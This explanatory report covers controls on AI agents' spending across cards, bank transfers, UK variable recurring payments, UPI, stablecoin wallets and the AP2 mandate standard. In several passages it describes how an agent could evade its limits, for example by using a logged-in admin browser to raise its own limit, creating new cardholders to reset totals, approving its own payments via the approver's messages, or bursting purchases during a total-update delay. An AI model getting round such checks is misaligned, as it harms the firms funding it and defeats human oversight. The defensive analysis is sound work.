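Stripe automatically tries to block purchases that look extremely risky or that suggest card testing, in which thieves try stolen card numbers. These defences usually affect fewer than 0.5% of authorizations and refuse individual purchases without locking the card. When Stripe suspects someone has stolen a card's details, it notifies the business and recommends cancelling and replacing the card automatically. Payhawk, which provides company expense cards, says a Visa fraud alert can block a card, and tells customers to contact support when that happens.

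The firm can also build its own card lock. Stripe suggests having an agent scan recent transactions for unfamiliar merchants, large amounts or odd hours, and deactivate the card if anything looks suspicious. But the sample command fetches settled transactions, which usually appear one or two days after authorization. By then the looping agent would have used up the firm's $50,000 credit line. Stripe also sends a notice each time it approves a purchase, and software that reads those notices could deactivate the card much sooner. The firm would need to make sure the spending agent can't access the key that reactivates the card.

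False alarms can be expensive. Stripe advises businesses to design fraud rules so that at least one in ten refusals stops real fraud. At exactly one in ten, a business refuses nine good purchases for each fraudulent one. If each good purchase refused costs it $30, those nine cost $270, so the rule saves money only if the fraud would have cost more than that.

Locks for missing receipts are much slower, as the table shows. The table draws on Mercury's *Enforcing spend policies with automatic card locking*, Ramp's *Automatically lock cards and funds* and Revolut's help pages.

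| Provider | When the card locks | What lifts the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | After a number of days that the firm chooses, with a warning 24 hours before | Completing the paperwork, or an administrator. The cardholder can also unlock it once for 24 hours without approval |
| Ramp | In its example, 7 days after a purchase with no receipt | Submitting the overdue receipt. An administrator can also pause locking for up to 30 days |
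| Revolut | 7, 14 or 30 days after the purchase, with a warning 24 hours before | Submitting all overdue expenses, unless an administrator has also locked the card |

Mercury's support page says that an administrator or the cardholder can unlock a frozen card before the employee completes the task. Mercury's launch press release overstates the rule by saying that frozen cards stay frozen until the task is complete.

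If the employee who makes two wrong $20 purchases a day had no receipts for them, a seven-day lock would stop the purchases after about $280, compared with $1,200 under monthly review. It would come far too late to stop the looping agent. The lock also checks only whether the paperwork exists, so an agent that files a receipt for every duplicate dataset keeps its card open.

Ramp says its connection for AI assistants can't yet pass on receipt files from a chat. Even when an agent's purchases are good, its user could therefore end up with a locked card unless someone submits the receipts another way. Mercury describes its lock in terms of employees and doesn't mention agent cards, so it is unclear whether the lock covers those cards.

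### Who can change the rules

These rules limit an agent only if it can't change them. With the agent cards that Mercury (2026) launched on August 11, the agent can read a card's details and spend with it, but only a person can create the card, change its limit or unfreeze it.

Mercury's ordinary virtual cards reverse this arrangement. A connected agent can create them and change their limits, but Mercury won't give it their full numbers. The agent therefore never has both a card's full number and the power to raise its limit. Customers can't turn these protections off. If a person freezes an agent card, the freeze takes effect right away and the agent can't undo it.

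The firm still has to choose the limits carefully. During setup, it chooses a daily, weekly or monthly limit, and Mercury says finer controls will come later. If the only limit is $1,000 a month, an agent could spend it all on one bad purchase. Each card has its own limit, so three agent cards at $1,000 a month could allow $3,000 of spending a month.

The division of powers also depends on Mercury telling people and software apart. It does so by refusing these changes through the connections meant for software and allowing them in its web and mobile apps. But some agents can operate a web browser, and one with access to a browser where an administrator is logged in to Mercury might be able to raise its own limit. The firm should therefore keep that login away from its agents.

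In the press release, Mercury says an agent "cannot bypass or change" its limits. Under the design Mercury describes, an agent cannot change them. That an agent cannot bypass them is a vendor's claim, and it is harder to guarantee because a merchant's final charge can exceed the amount the issuer approved.

Ramp relies more on the individual card. Ramp says the agent gets a single-use number that works at one merchant, up to the amount requested, so a stolen number is of little use. But the agent can request another number for its next purchase, so its total spending depends on a different limit. Ramp's *Payments* explains that the agent has no identity of its own and uses the funds, limits and permissions of the person who connected it. If that person can spend $10,000 a month, the agent may be able to as well, unless the firm restricts it to a smaller fund.

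Ramp claims in its marketing material, *AI agent spending controls*, that such cards "prevent overspending at the point of transaction". That is plausible for one purchase, but it doesn't cover an agent that makes 50 purchases instead of ten. Ramp's agent cards don't support subscriptions or later charges to a stored card, which makes them less useful but keeps an agent from committing the firm to monthly payments.

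Privacy.com, a virtual card service, gives the agent far more power. Anthropic's *Privacy.com*, a directory page for a tool that connects the service to the AI model Claude, lists functions for creating cards, reading their numbers, unpausing them and changing their spending limits. An agent free to use all of these could unpause a card and raise its own limit. The limit would restrict the agent reliably only if the user withheld some of the functions or approved each use.

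Some business card providers also let agents create cards. Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026) says that customer-set controls limit what an agent can do with a card it has issued. The Paypers reports a similar claim from Sunrate, a payments company, that its agents can create and manage cards within the customer's limits and approval policies. Both descriptions come from the vendors themselves. It matters whether one limit covers all the cards together, because an agent that creates ten cards with separate $1,000 limits can spend $10,000.

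Stripe's limit on a cardholder solves this problem, because spending on every new card counts towards the same total. But Stripe also lets businesses give agents permission to create cardholders. An agent with that permission could create a new cardholder, issue it a card, and start again with a total of zero.

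## Card documentation: how spending can pass a limit

The firm's bill can exceed the agent's $1,000 limit even if the agent can't change that limit. The issuer checks a purchase against the limit only when deciding whether to approve it, and its running total of spending may be slightly out of date. The merchant may later charge a different amount, and sometimes another company makes the approval decision for the issuer.

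### Delays in the running total

Stripe adds up spending on a "best-effort" basis, and a purchase can take up to 30 seconds to appear in the total. Until then, Stripe checks the agent's next purchases against the old total.

Suppose Stripe approves five $20 purchases a second, so the agent spends $100 a second. If every purchase takes the full 30 seconds to appear in the total, the total doesn't reach $1,000 until 40 seconds after the start, by which time the agent has spent $4,000. The overshoot is roughly r × p × L, where L is the delay in the total, which gives $3,000 here. The looping agent, with one purchase every 10 seconds, would overshoot by only about $60.

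A single agent filling in checkout pages is unlikely to make five purchases a second. Each merchant has to take the order and send its own payment request, and it may refuse a customer who orders the same dataset repeatedly. Stripe's fraud checks might also wrongly flag the burst as card testing. But 50 agents under one shared limit, each buying something every 10 seconds, would make five purchases a second between them.

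Running out of funds can also end a burst, because Stripe warns of delays in the spending total, not in the hold it places on the balance. A $2,000 balance should therefore stop the burst after 100 purchases, or 20 seconds. A $50,000 credit line would cover the whole overshoot.

Expensive purchases can cause the same problem with far fewer transactions. If three agents each buy a $900 licence within a few seconds, Stripe could approve all three while its recorded spending total is still zero. A $25 per-purchase limit would block those licences and cap 150 purchases in 30 seconds at $3,750.

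The firm can avoid the delay by keeping its own ledger on the server that Stripe contacts before approving a purchase. When a request arrives, the server checks the remaining budget and reserves the amount in a single step before approving the purchase. If the agent has spent $980 of a $1,000 limit and two $20 requests arrive together, the server approves one and refuses the other. If checking and reserving were separate steps, both requests could be approved against the same $20. Formance's *Issuing financial host* describes a ledger that makes a similar reservation by moving the money for each approved purchase into a hold account labelled with that authorization.

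### Charges that grow or arrive late

A merchant that needs more money than it first requested can ask the issuer for an increase. In Stripe's example, a hotel places a $100 hold and later asks for another $20 for room service. The firm's server can refuse the $20, but the original $100 stays approved. A firm with its own ledger should treat the increase like a new purchase and reserve the money before approving it.

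But merchants don't always ask. Increase's *Card Payment lifecycle* explains that restaurants sometimes collect the bill and the tip together without requesting an increase. Stripe gives an example in which a merchant gets approval for $75 and collects $92. Fuel pumps can have a much larger gap. Some get approval for $1 and then submit the full price, according to CBNA's *Why did a transaction post that was above the Limit set?*

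Stripe's *Enable overcapture* notes that the amount a merchant can add depends on the card network, the country and the type of merchant. Visa's guidance for online grocers refers to a 15% tolerance, which lets a merchant collect a little more than the approved amount without asking again. Elavon's *Card brand changes February 2021* (2021) reports that Visa removed such tolerances in the European Economic Area, including one that let merchants add up to 20% for a tip.

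If all 50 of the agent's purchases cost 15% more than the approved amount, a month of purchases approved for $1,000 would cost $1,150. That is unlikely for an agent buying data at fixed prices, but an agent that books travel or orders food will regularly receive late charges. The firm can allow for them by setting the limit at about $870, or its ledger can reserve $23 for each $20 purchase and release the unused $3 once the merchant collects.

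A merchant can also collect money without approval, in what the card industry calls a force post. *Force-Post Simulation*, from the card processor Galileo, states that Galileo has to post every settlement even if no authorization matches it. Alviere's *What is a force-post transaction?* describes a merchant whose second request fails for lack of funds. The merchant then enters the code from an earlier approval by hand, and the charge overdraws the account, so a prepaid balance doesn't completely cap the bill.

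A single-use card doesn't stop force posts either. In one of Stripe's scenarios, a $15 purchase uses up the card and Stripe cancels it, but a $5 force post still goes through. The firm can only dispute the extra $5. But force posts seem to be a small risk for most purchases. In *Force Posts*, Privacy.com tells customers that it can't block them, but that merchants generally use them only when they face a serious loss from fraud, such as a rental car nobody returns.

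Locking the card doesn't undo earlier approvals, and hotels, airlines and car rental companies can collect up to 31 days after approval, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*. If someone locks the looping agent's card after five minutes, the firm still owes $600 for 30 purchases unless the merchants cancel them.

Late collection can also let an agent spend the same money twice. Increase releases most holds after 7 days, and those for hotels and rental cars after 30, but a merchant can technically still collect afterwards. Suppose the agent uses a prepaid balance to order $300 of equipment, and the merchant collects on day 10. Increase would have released the $300 on day 7, so the agent could already have spent it on something else. The firm's ledger should keep the money reserved until the merchant collects or cancels, even if the issuer has released its hold.

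Marqeta's *Card Network Certifications* says that since 17 April 2026, Visa has by default blocked collection of late charges on cards that issuers have listed for certain reasons, including closed, lost and stolen cards. Alviere's statement that issuers can't block force posts is therefore too strong for some Visa cards. But issuers can opt out, and the block doesn't cover cards listed as expired or "do not honor". A card can also lose this protection if the processor approves another purchase after the issuer lists it.

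The reasons Marqeta lists don't include a temporary freeze. Closing a runaway agent's card may therefore stop charges that freezing it wouldn't, but it could also block payments the firm still owes for legitimate purchases.

### Decisions by the network or by default

If an issuer's system is unavailable, the card network can approve or refuse purchases in its place. According to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, every issuer using VisaNet has this backup and sets its own parameters for it, such as the number of transactions. Visa also offers a version that uses AI to study each cardholder's past transactions. Visa claims this version could reduce refusals by up to 50% in some cases, according to Finextra's *Visa uses AI to reduce declined transactions during service outages*. Fewer refusals help a shopper whose bank is offline, but Visa can't determine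 from past purchases how much of this month's $1,000 the agent has left.

Marqeta's *STIPs on the Visa Network* (2026) records one such switch. On 26 August 2026, Marqeta found that Visa was deciding purchases in place of Marqeta's real-time system, and 67 minutes later it announced that the problem was over. In that time the looping agent would attempt about 400 purchases worth $8,000 in total. How many Visa approved would depend on the issuer's settings, so the firm should ask its issuer what those settings are and whether they include low caps on the amount and number of purchases.

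A network approval can also make the balance look too high. If the network approves a purchase that Stripe refused, the merchant can still collect the money, but Stripe doesn't hold it, so the agent could spend the same money elsewhere. The firm's ledger should deduct these purchases as soon as Stripe reports them.

If only the firm's own server enforces the $1,000 budget, the agent can also overspend when that server fails. With approval as the default, the looping agent can spend $7,200 during an hour's outage. A fast enough burst of payment requests could cause the outage by overloading the server. Making refusal the default prevents this overspending, but it doesn't control what the network does when Stripe itself is down. To notice an outage quickly, the firm can set an alert for decisions that Stripe records as due to a server timeout or error.

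A purchase can bypass a limit set on one card network by going through another. Visa's payment controls cover only transactions that VisaNet processes (Visa, 2026), but many American debit cards also work on a second network, such as Pulse, and the merchant's bank may send the purchase through that network instead. The issuer receives the authorization request either way, so the firm should keep its main limit with the issuer.

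### What category codes miss

An agent can also stay within its limit and spend the money on the wrong things. Ramp's *How to set spending controls for AI agents* points out that an agent with a cap of $500 per purchase can still buy from a vendor it shouldn't use, and recommends category rules to prevent this. These rules restrict which sellers the agent can use, but not what it buys from them. If the firm allows a general marketplace so that its agent can buy a software licence, the agent can also buy a games console there.

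The codes also change. Visa and Mastercard both introduced new ones in April 2026, including Mastercard codes for hotels and airlines, according to Marqeta. If a hotel moves to a new code, payments to it may be declined under a list of allowed categories until someone updates the list, but may go through under a list of blocked categories.

Marqeta reports that Mastercard is adding itemized digital receipts to the message that merchants' banks send at clearing. Clearing comes after approval, so the receipts can't stop a purchase, but they could help a bookkeeper find the console within days instead of at the end of the month. The console could be refused at checkout only if the merchant identified the goods first, as happens with some benefit cards.

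Until issuers get that information, the firm can create a card for each marketplace order and cap it at the item's price. The agent could still buy the wrong item, but it couldn't get approval for one that costs more than the cap.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the remedies by what each one bounds.

| Remedy | What it bounds | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Small per-purchase limit | The approved cost of each purchase | Many small purchases, and final charges above the approved amount |
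| Single-use card | The number of ordinary purchases on one card number | A larger final charge, a force post, or purchases on a new card |
| Limited prepaid funds | The total of approved purchases, until someone adds money | Late charges, force posts, and network approvals without a hold |
| Refusal as the default on timeout | Spending while the firm's server is down | Purchases that the network approves |
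| The firm's own ledger, with reservations | The approved total, without the issuer's delay | Charges that never reach the firm's server |

Fluz's *Create Single Use Virtual Cards* advises customers to add a spending limit and a lock date if a second charge would be a real loss. Fluz recommends a lifetime limit, because a daily or monthly limit resets and the card could spend again if someone unlocked it. A merchant's test of the card can also lock it before the agent has bought anything. Ramp's agent card numbers expire after the first authorization or after 12 hours, whichever comes first, but Ramp warns that some bill-payment services have trouble accepting them.

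The ledger and the prepaid balance work well together because they fail in different ways. The example firm could enforce its $1,000 budget with a ledger, refuse purchases on timeout, and keep $1,200 in the account behind the card with no automatic top-up. If a programming error made the ledger approve everything, the balance would still stop new approvals at $1,200. If the agent occasionally needed a $400 licence, the firm could keep a $25 per-purchase limit on the main card and have a person create a single-use card for the licence.

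Some firms can't build this with their current provider. Under Bridge's default settings, for example, a ledger can record spending but can't block it, so the firm would have to rely on the provider's limits and on keeping little money available to the card.

### Issuers' promises

Some issuers describe their limits as absolute. Mercury tells customers that an agent "can never spend above these limits". Ramp's *What happens if a purchase exceeds the available funds?* says Ramp automatically declines any transaction above the limit of a fund, which is a budget that Ramp's cards draw on. Both promises are plausible for the approval of a new purchase, but they are too strong as guarantees about the final bill unless the issuer can also refuse late charges or agrees to absorb them. Mercury's agent cards run on the Mastercard network, and Mercury's *Processing times for card transactions* says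 merchants have up to 30 business days to process or cancel a payment.

Ramp's *Decline Buffers* describes an optional setting that approves purchases slightly above a fund's limit. In its example, a fund has a $100 weekly limit, a 10% buffer and $99 of spending. Ramp approves a $6 purchase, which takes the total to $105, and then refuses further purchases. Ramp suggests a 10% buffer, with a default cap of $10,000, and ordinary employees can't see the buffer in advance. An employee who connects an agent to a $1,000 fund with a 10% buffer might therefore not know that Ramp will approve spending of up to $1,100.

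Other issuers offer similar exceptions. Highnote's *Over-Limit Transactions* describes how card programmes can approve purchases above the credit limit if the business turns the feature on. Stripe is more open about the weak points of its limits. Its instructions for setting them include warnings about the 30-second delay and about tips and fees added later.

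## Bank transfers, digital wallets and payments between machines

A merchant can raise the final price of a card purchase because it collects the money in a separate step after approval. A bank transfer happens in a single step, with the payer's bank sending the exact amount in the instruction, so a tip or late charge can't push spending past a limit. But the recipient may have the money within seconds, and getting it back depends largely on their cooperation or on legal rights that vary by country.

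This makes a limit more valuable. Suppose the firm can recover a share v of the bad spending it finds later. In a runaway month, a $1,000 limit cuts spending from $50,000 to $1,000, which saves the firm

(1 − v) × $49,000.

The limit saves $49,000 if refunds and disputes would have returned none of the money, and $24,500 if they would have returned half.

A bank account also has no credit limit to cap the loss, as a credit card does. If the firm keeps $200,000 in its main account and lets the agent send transfers freely, it can lose the full amount in a single wrong transfer. The simplest protection is a separate account that holds only the agent's budget and has no overdraft.

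### Business bank accounts

Business accounts often separate the right to propose a payment from the right to approve it, and Mercury applies this to agents. An AI assistant connected to a Mercury account can request a payment to an existing recipient, but a person must approve it in Mercury before any money moves. Even when the firm's own rules don't require approval, the person who requested the payment must still approve it.

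Reimbursements are an exception. If the person who connected the assistant can approve employees' expense claims, the assistant can too, and Mercury then pays the claim with no further approval. The assistant can also submit claims, so a firm should either check whether one agent could both submit and approve a claim, or withhold the permission to approve.

Mercury's *Send Money* describes two ways for firms that write their own software to send money. One command queues the payment until a person approves it. The person who created the software's access token can't give that approval, and no setting changes this. A sole owner whose agent uses the owner's token therefore has nobody to approve the agent's payments.

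The other command sends the payment immediately and skips the firm's approval rules. Mercury accepts it only from internet addresses that the firm has listed in advance. This checks only which machine sent the instruction, so an agent running on a listed server would pass regardless of the payment. The firm can prevent this by giving the agent a token that covers only the command that queues payments.

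Direct payments have one protection against loops. By default, Mercury refuses a second payment with the same recipient, account, amount and method within 24 hours. If an agent got stuck paying one seller $20 over and over, only the first payment would go through. The rule would also block the purchase of a different dataset from the same seller at the same price, and it wouldn't stop a loop in which the amount or the seller changed each time.

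Meow, which also provides business accounts, relies more on limiting amounts. Arvanaghi (2026) explains in *Permissions, Toggles, and Caps* that each instruction from an agent goes through Meow's own server before it reaches the bank. The customer can cap each type of payment and each agent, set a daily ceiling across all agents and payment types, and require a second person's approval for payments above a threshold. Wires and ACH transfers, the ordinary American bank transfers, are off until the customer turns them on.

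Each of these limits catches payments that the others miss. With a $500 approval threshold and no other limit, an agent could send any number of $499 transfers without approval. A $2,000 daily ceiling would stop it after four a day. But a daily ceiling is a poor substitute for a monthly one, because keeping the agent to $1,000 a month would require a daily ceiling of about $33, which would block a $400 software licence.

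People can approve payments in Meow's system through text messages, Telegram, Meow's dashboard or the AI assistant Claude, according to *Spend Controls for AI Agents* (Arvanaghi, 2026). An agent that can read and answer the approver's messages might be able to approve its own payment, so a firm should choose a channel the agent can't use. Meow claims that nobody can bypass limits enforced on its server, but as with Mercury's cards, the firm still has to keep the account holder's login away from the agent.

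### Standing consents in the UK

In the UK, a customer can give standing permission for variable recurring payments (VRPs), which can differ in amount within limits that the customer's bank enforces. *Variable Recurring Payments (VRPs)*, a proposal from OBIE, the body that developed the UK's open banking standards, sets out the procedure. The customer agrees the limits with a payment provider, a regulated company that sends payment instructions to banks for its customers. The customer then confirms the limits with the bank through its usual security checks, and the provider can then request payments without the customer being present.

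The table shows the main settings, which come from OBIE's proposal and Open Banking UK's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*.

| Setting | What a consent can contain |
|---|---|
| Amount per payment | A maximum, such as £100 |
| Amount per period | A maximum total per day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year, such as £1,000 a month. One consent can have up to six of these, one for each length |
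| Start of the period | The calendar or the date of the consent. Fortnights should run from the date of the consent |
| First, incomplete period | A proportionate amount. A £31 monthly limit that starts on 15 October allows £17 that month |
| Payee | Fixed, unless the bank and the provider have a contract that allows the payee to vary |
| End date | Optional. Without one, the consent has no expiry |

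For shopping and other commercial payments, *Creating a cVRP Consent*, from the payments company Modulr, requires each consent to include a maximum per payment and at least one limit per period.

The provider and the bank both check every payment. The provider must not submit a payment outside the limits, and the bank must not carry one out. If the bank's check works, a fault in the agent or in the provider's software isn't enough to break the limit.

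The total counts outgoing payments and does not subtract refunds. If an agent with a £1,000 monthly limit buys a £600 licence and returns it for a refund, it still has only £400 left that month. Payments the bank rejected don't count.

Each consent also has its own limit on total spending, and the standard doesn't combine these limits. If a firm buys from eight sellers under consents of £250 a month each, its agent can spend £2,000 a month. The agent can't increase this amount by itself, because the customer has to confirm every new consent with the bank. But a firm that wants one budget for all its sellers needs another way to enforce it, such as a separate account.

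Some providers add a velocity limit. Plaid's *What are Variable Recurring Payments* gives a cap of five payments per consent per minute. An agent that tried to spend £20 every 10 seconds would make five payments a minute instead of six, so a £1,000 budget would last about 10 minutes instead of just over eight. Someone who noticed in time could cancel the consent, but payments already in progress might still go through.

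The UK's competition authority required nine banks to support variable recurring payments (VRPs), but only for moving money between a customer's own accounts, which excludes shopping. A commercial scheme followed in 2026, according to The Paypers' *Modulr launches commercial VRP for its Collections Hub*. The scheme's payments use Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system.

Agents have only begun to use bank payments. In September 2026, GoCardless (2026) announced what it called the first such payment in the UK, a donation to the charity Trussell. The donor chose £5, £10 or £15 a month in a chat with an agent and entered bank details for a Direct Debit, an older way for organizations to collect money from bank accounts. Because the donor chose the amount, the payment didn't test a limit on the agent's spending.

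*Papa John's AI agent pays from a bank account* (Dina, 2026) reports a closer test from November, in which the pizza chain's agent helped a customer order pizzas and paid from the customer's bank account through a VRP connection. The pilot involved Lloyds and NatWest, whose VRP systems had not handled an agent's payment before. According to TechRadar's *This is possibly the last Black Friday as we know it*, the customer set per-transaction and monthly limits and confirmed the order before the agent paid. The payment shows that the connection works, but neither article describes an attempt to exceed the limits, which would have tested whether the bank would refuse the payment.

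The pilot was part of a programme run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, which chose 21 companies from 199 applicants (Russell, 2026, *TrueLayer selected for FCA's Supercharged Sandbox to test agentic payments*). The FCA also plans rules on agents' identity, their authority to act for a customer and who is accountable (PYMNTS, 2026, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*).

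### Reserved funds in India

A VRP limit caps future payments but doesn't set any money aside, so the account may be empty when the agent tries to pay. India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets customers reserve the money first. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) operates UPI, which handled 24.51 billion payments in August 2026. With a type of UPI mandate called Reserve Pay, a customer reserves an amount for one merchant, who can then collect several payments from it. The money can come from a bank account, a credit card or a credit line, according to NPCI's *Brand Guideline*.

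A customer can reserve at most ₹10,000, or about $105, for up to 90 days, according to Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs*. *NPCI Circulars*, a third-party digest of NPCI's rules, adds that the cap applies per merchant and that a customer can have only one active reservation with each. Any unspent money becomes available again when the reservation expires, according to Cashfree, another payments company.

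The merchant can collect only from the reserved amount, so two payments can't use the same rupees. The allowance also doesn't reset each day or month. Once the agent has spent ₹10,000 with a grocer, the customer has to authorize a new reservation. But reservations of that size with ten merchants could expose the customer to ₹100,000 of losses, and the customer can't use money reserved in a bank account for anything else.

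At current exchange rates, one reservation would cover only five of the example firm's $20 purchases, so the cap suits groceries better than business spending. Banks and NPCI may revisit the cap for agents, according to Republic World's *Government Reportedly Plans to Introduce Agentic AI-Powered Payments on UPI*. The article also mentions UPI Circle, which lets an account holder delegate payments to a second user, a role an agent could fill.

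In early 2026, the payments company Razorpay and NPCI demonstrated AI assistants that could find products and pay for them through UPI, with partners including Anthropic and the online grocer BigBasket, according to Mondaq's *FinTales March 2026* (2026). Pine Labs later launched a system that lets an agent complete UPI payments after the customer authorizes it once.

A national system has taken longer. NPCI was developing a Unified Agent Protocol to register agents and verify their authority to pay. Kawale (2026), in *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol*, reports that NPCI would not see what an agent bought. It could therefore help enforce a limit on the amount spent but could not judge the purchase itself. In September, Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported that the protocol was on hold while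 NPCI worked out how to protect users and who would be liable when an agent misbehaves.

### Digital wallets

Some agents pay with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. A stablecoin payment needs a signature made with a private key, a secret number that controls the wallet. An agent that holds the key can sign any payment the wallet can cover.

Fireblocks, which provides wallets to companies, keeps the key away from the agent. The agent asks Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks first checks the request against the company's rules. The company can set a maximum per payment, an hourly or daily total, a list of permitted recipients, and an amount above which a person must approve. Fireblocks' agent software has no spending limit of its own. An attacker who took over the agent's computer could still request payments, but Fireblocks would sign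 only those within the rules.

As with a prepaid card, the wallet's balance is a second limit, which holds even if someone has set the other rules wrongly. Fireblocks recommends small balances and scheduled top-ups. Software that refilled the wallet whenever it ran low would remove the limit. With weekly top-ups of $250, the agent could spend no more than $1,000 over four weeks, or $1,250 in a month with five top-ups.

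Fireblocks warns that a company can't reverse these transfers, even if it later discovers a bad payment. The blockchain keeps a permanent record of each transfer, which a bookkeeper can still compare with what the agent's wallet signed. Fireblocks also advises companies to require two approvals for any change to the rules.

Changing a spending limit can reset the count of what an agent has already spent. Dakota, a platform for stablecoin and bank payments, describes this problem in *Amend a mandate*, part of an early-access product. A Dakota mandate sets what an agent may spend. Previously, a customer who wanted to change the amount had to cancel the mandate and create another, whose spending total started at zero.

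Suppose an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the customer raises the limit to $20,000. Under the old method, the agent could have spent another $20,000, for a total of $29,000 that month. Dakota now keeps the running total when the customer changes the limit, so the agent has $11,000 left. If the customer instead lowers the limit to $8,000, the agent can't pay anyone until the next month.

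Someone other than the signer tied to the mandate must sign the change. The signature covers the new rule and its version number, so nobody can reuse it to make another change later. But customers can't switch a mandate from a monthly to a weekly limit this way. They have to cancel it and create a new one, which gives the agent a fresh budget.

Dakota also distinguishes between a limit for each payee and a limit for all payees together. If a mandate caps each payee at $10,000, it allows $30,000 of spending with three payees and $320,000 with 32, the most a mandate can have. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the mandate also limits the total amount or number of payments across all payees.

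### Payments of a cent or less

Agents can also buy data or computing one request at a time, for a cent or less. One system for this is x402, from the crypto exchange Coinbase. Its name refers to 402, the web's status code for "Payment Required". An agent asks a website for data, and the site replies with a price. The agent sends the request again with a signed payment authorization. A service that works for the seller, called a facilitator, settles the payment on a blockchain, and the site supplies the data.

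With a Fireblocks wallet, the limit applies when the agent asks for the signature. Fireblocks recommends authorizations for an exact amount over those that let the seller charge anything up to a maximum. With an exact authorization, the final charge can't differ from the approved amount, as it can with cards.

On June 10, 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Pay for Machines, a service for rapid payments as small as a fraction of a cent. Companies can set spending limits that software enforces, and the payments can settle through cards, bank accounts or stablecoins. Weiss (2026) reports that Mastercard records agents' permissions on blockchains so that several parties can check them. Agents' payments were still a small fraction of commerce at the time, so these limits had been used little at scale.

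At these prices, a per-purchase limit does little to control total spending. Suppose a faulty agent makes ten one-cent payments a second from a wallet with plenty of money. The table shows the most it could spend in an hour under different limits, assuming the daily limit doesn't reset during that time.

| Limit | One hour at one cent a payment | 30 days at one cent a payment | One hour if sellers charge the most allowed |
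|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per payment | $360 | $259,200 | $36,000 |
| $0.02 per payment | $360 | $259,200 | $720 |
| $33 a day in total | $33 | $990 | $33 |

Fireblocks suggests a cap of $1 or less per payment, but $1 is 100 times the price in this example. Lowering the cap to two cents makes no difference while sellers charge one cent. To keep this agent within $1,000 over 30 days using only a per-payment cap, the firm would have to spread the money over 25.9 million payments and set the cap at about four thousandths of a cent. The wallet would then refuse every normal purchase. A rule that a person must approve payments above $25 would never apply.

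The daily limit stops the agent after 3,300 payments, or 5 minutes 30 seconds. A two-cent cap per payment is still worth adding, because without it a seller could quote $33 for a one-cent item and take the whole day's budget at once.

A delay in updating the running total matters less here than it does for cards. With a 30-second delay, ten one-cent payments a second would overshoot the limit by only $3. A bigger risk is that each payment method has its own limit. An agent with separate $33 daily limits for card, bank account and stablecoin payments could spend $99 a day. Mastercard's announcement doesn't specify whether one limit covers all three. Recording the agent's permission on a blockchain doesn't prevent overspending either, because two sellers could both see that the agent may spend $33 and each accept $33 unless someone adds up the payments before they go through.

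## Payment standards: spending instructions signed by the buyer

A $1,000 card limit caps what the example agent spends, but the issuer has no record of what the firm asked the agent to buy. Several companies and standards bodies want to provide that record through a mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may buy and pay for on someone's behalf. For example, the firm could sign a mandate for one copy of a particular dataset from either of two sellers, for no more than $25, before Friday. The seller and the payment companies could then check the purchase against those conditions before any money moves.

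The firm signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the text since. The agent can't change $25 to $250 without failing that check. But the check happens only where a merchant or payment company asks for a mandate. If the agent also has a reusable card number, it can buy from a shop that doesn't ask for one, and only the card limit applies.

### How AP2 works

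The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a public design for such mandates. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its passwordless login standards. Version 0.2 of AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text from a web page or another source manipulates a model. It treats every AI agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary, predictable software to perform each check.

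AP2 divides a purchase into two records. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment, including the credential provider, which is the wallet or other service that supplies the payment details. Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, and a closed mandate describes one exact purchase.

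If someone at the firm is available at checkout, they approve the final cart and sign the closed mandates. If nobody will be available, the agent drafts open mandates in advance, and a person reads and signs them on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, such as a wallet app, which must not rely on an AI model. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's secret key.

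The agent then finds the dataset for $20. The seller signs the cart to fix its contents and price, and the agent signs closed mandates for it. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks the purchase against the firm's conditions and, if the purchase meets them, releases a payment token that stands in for the card number. The seller checks the cart against the open checkout mandate before charging the token, and the seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart. A seller or credential provider that can't tell whether a purchase meets a condition can send it back for a person to approve.

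| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Permitted merchants and items | The buyer | The merchant |
| Closed checkout | One exact cart, already signed by the merchant | The agent, or the buyer if present | The merchant |
| Open payment | Conditions on the amount, payee, timing and total | The buyer | The credential provider, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network |
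| Closed payment | The exact amount, payee and payment method | The agent, or the buyer if present | The same companies |

In AP2's sample data, a buyer signs open mandates for one pair of gold sneakers at up to $200 from a single shop. The mandates expire after an hour, and the agent uses them to buy a $199 pair.

AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign for the buyer after obtaining the buyer's consent. One company may play several of the roles, or all of them. Combining roles is simpler to set up, but it loses some of the protection of having separate parties authorize and check a payment, because a fault in that company's software could affect both the consent and the check.

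The check on the goods is weaker than the check on the money because only the merchant has to apply it. A condition on items lists the product numbers the buyer will accept, which could stop an agent from buying a games console at a shop that also sells software. To protect the buyer's privacy, the payment companies normally receive a code that identifies the cart instead of a list of its contents. A dishonest seller could therefore skip the check and take the payment, leaving the firm to use the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

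A mandate for one copy of a dataset could also prevent some duplicate purchases that a card issuer misses, since the agent would need another mandate to buy a second copy. But the agent drafts the mandates, so if it drafts one for a dataset the firm already owns and the person signs without checking, every later check will pass.

A faulty agent might also try to use one mandate at two shops at once. AP2 prohibits agents from doing this, but a faulty agent may not comply. AP2 suggests having ordinary software inspect each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. Credential providers, networks and processors may also reject an overlapping mandate, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

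### Limits on the payment

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight conditions that a buyer can attach to a payment. The table shows the five that matter most for a budget, with settings the example firm might choose for March.

| Condition | What the checker compares | Example setting |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The price of this payment with a maximum and, optionally, a minimum | No more than $500 |
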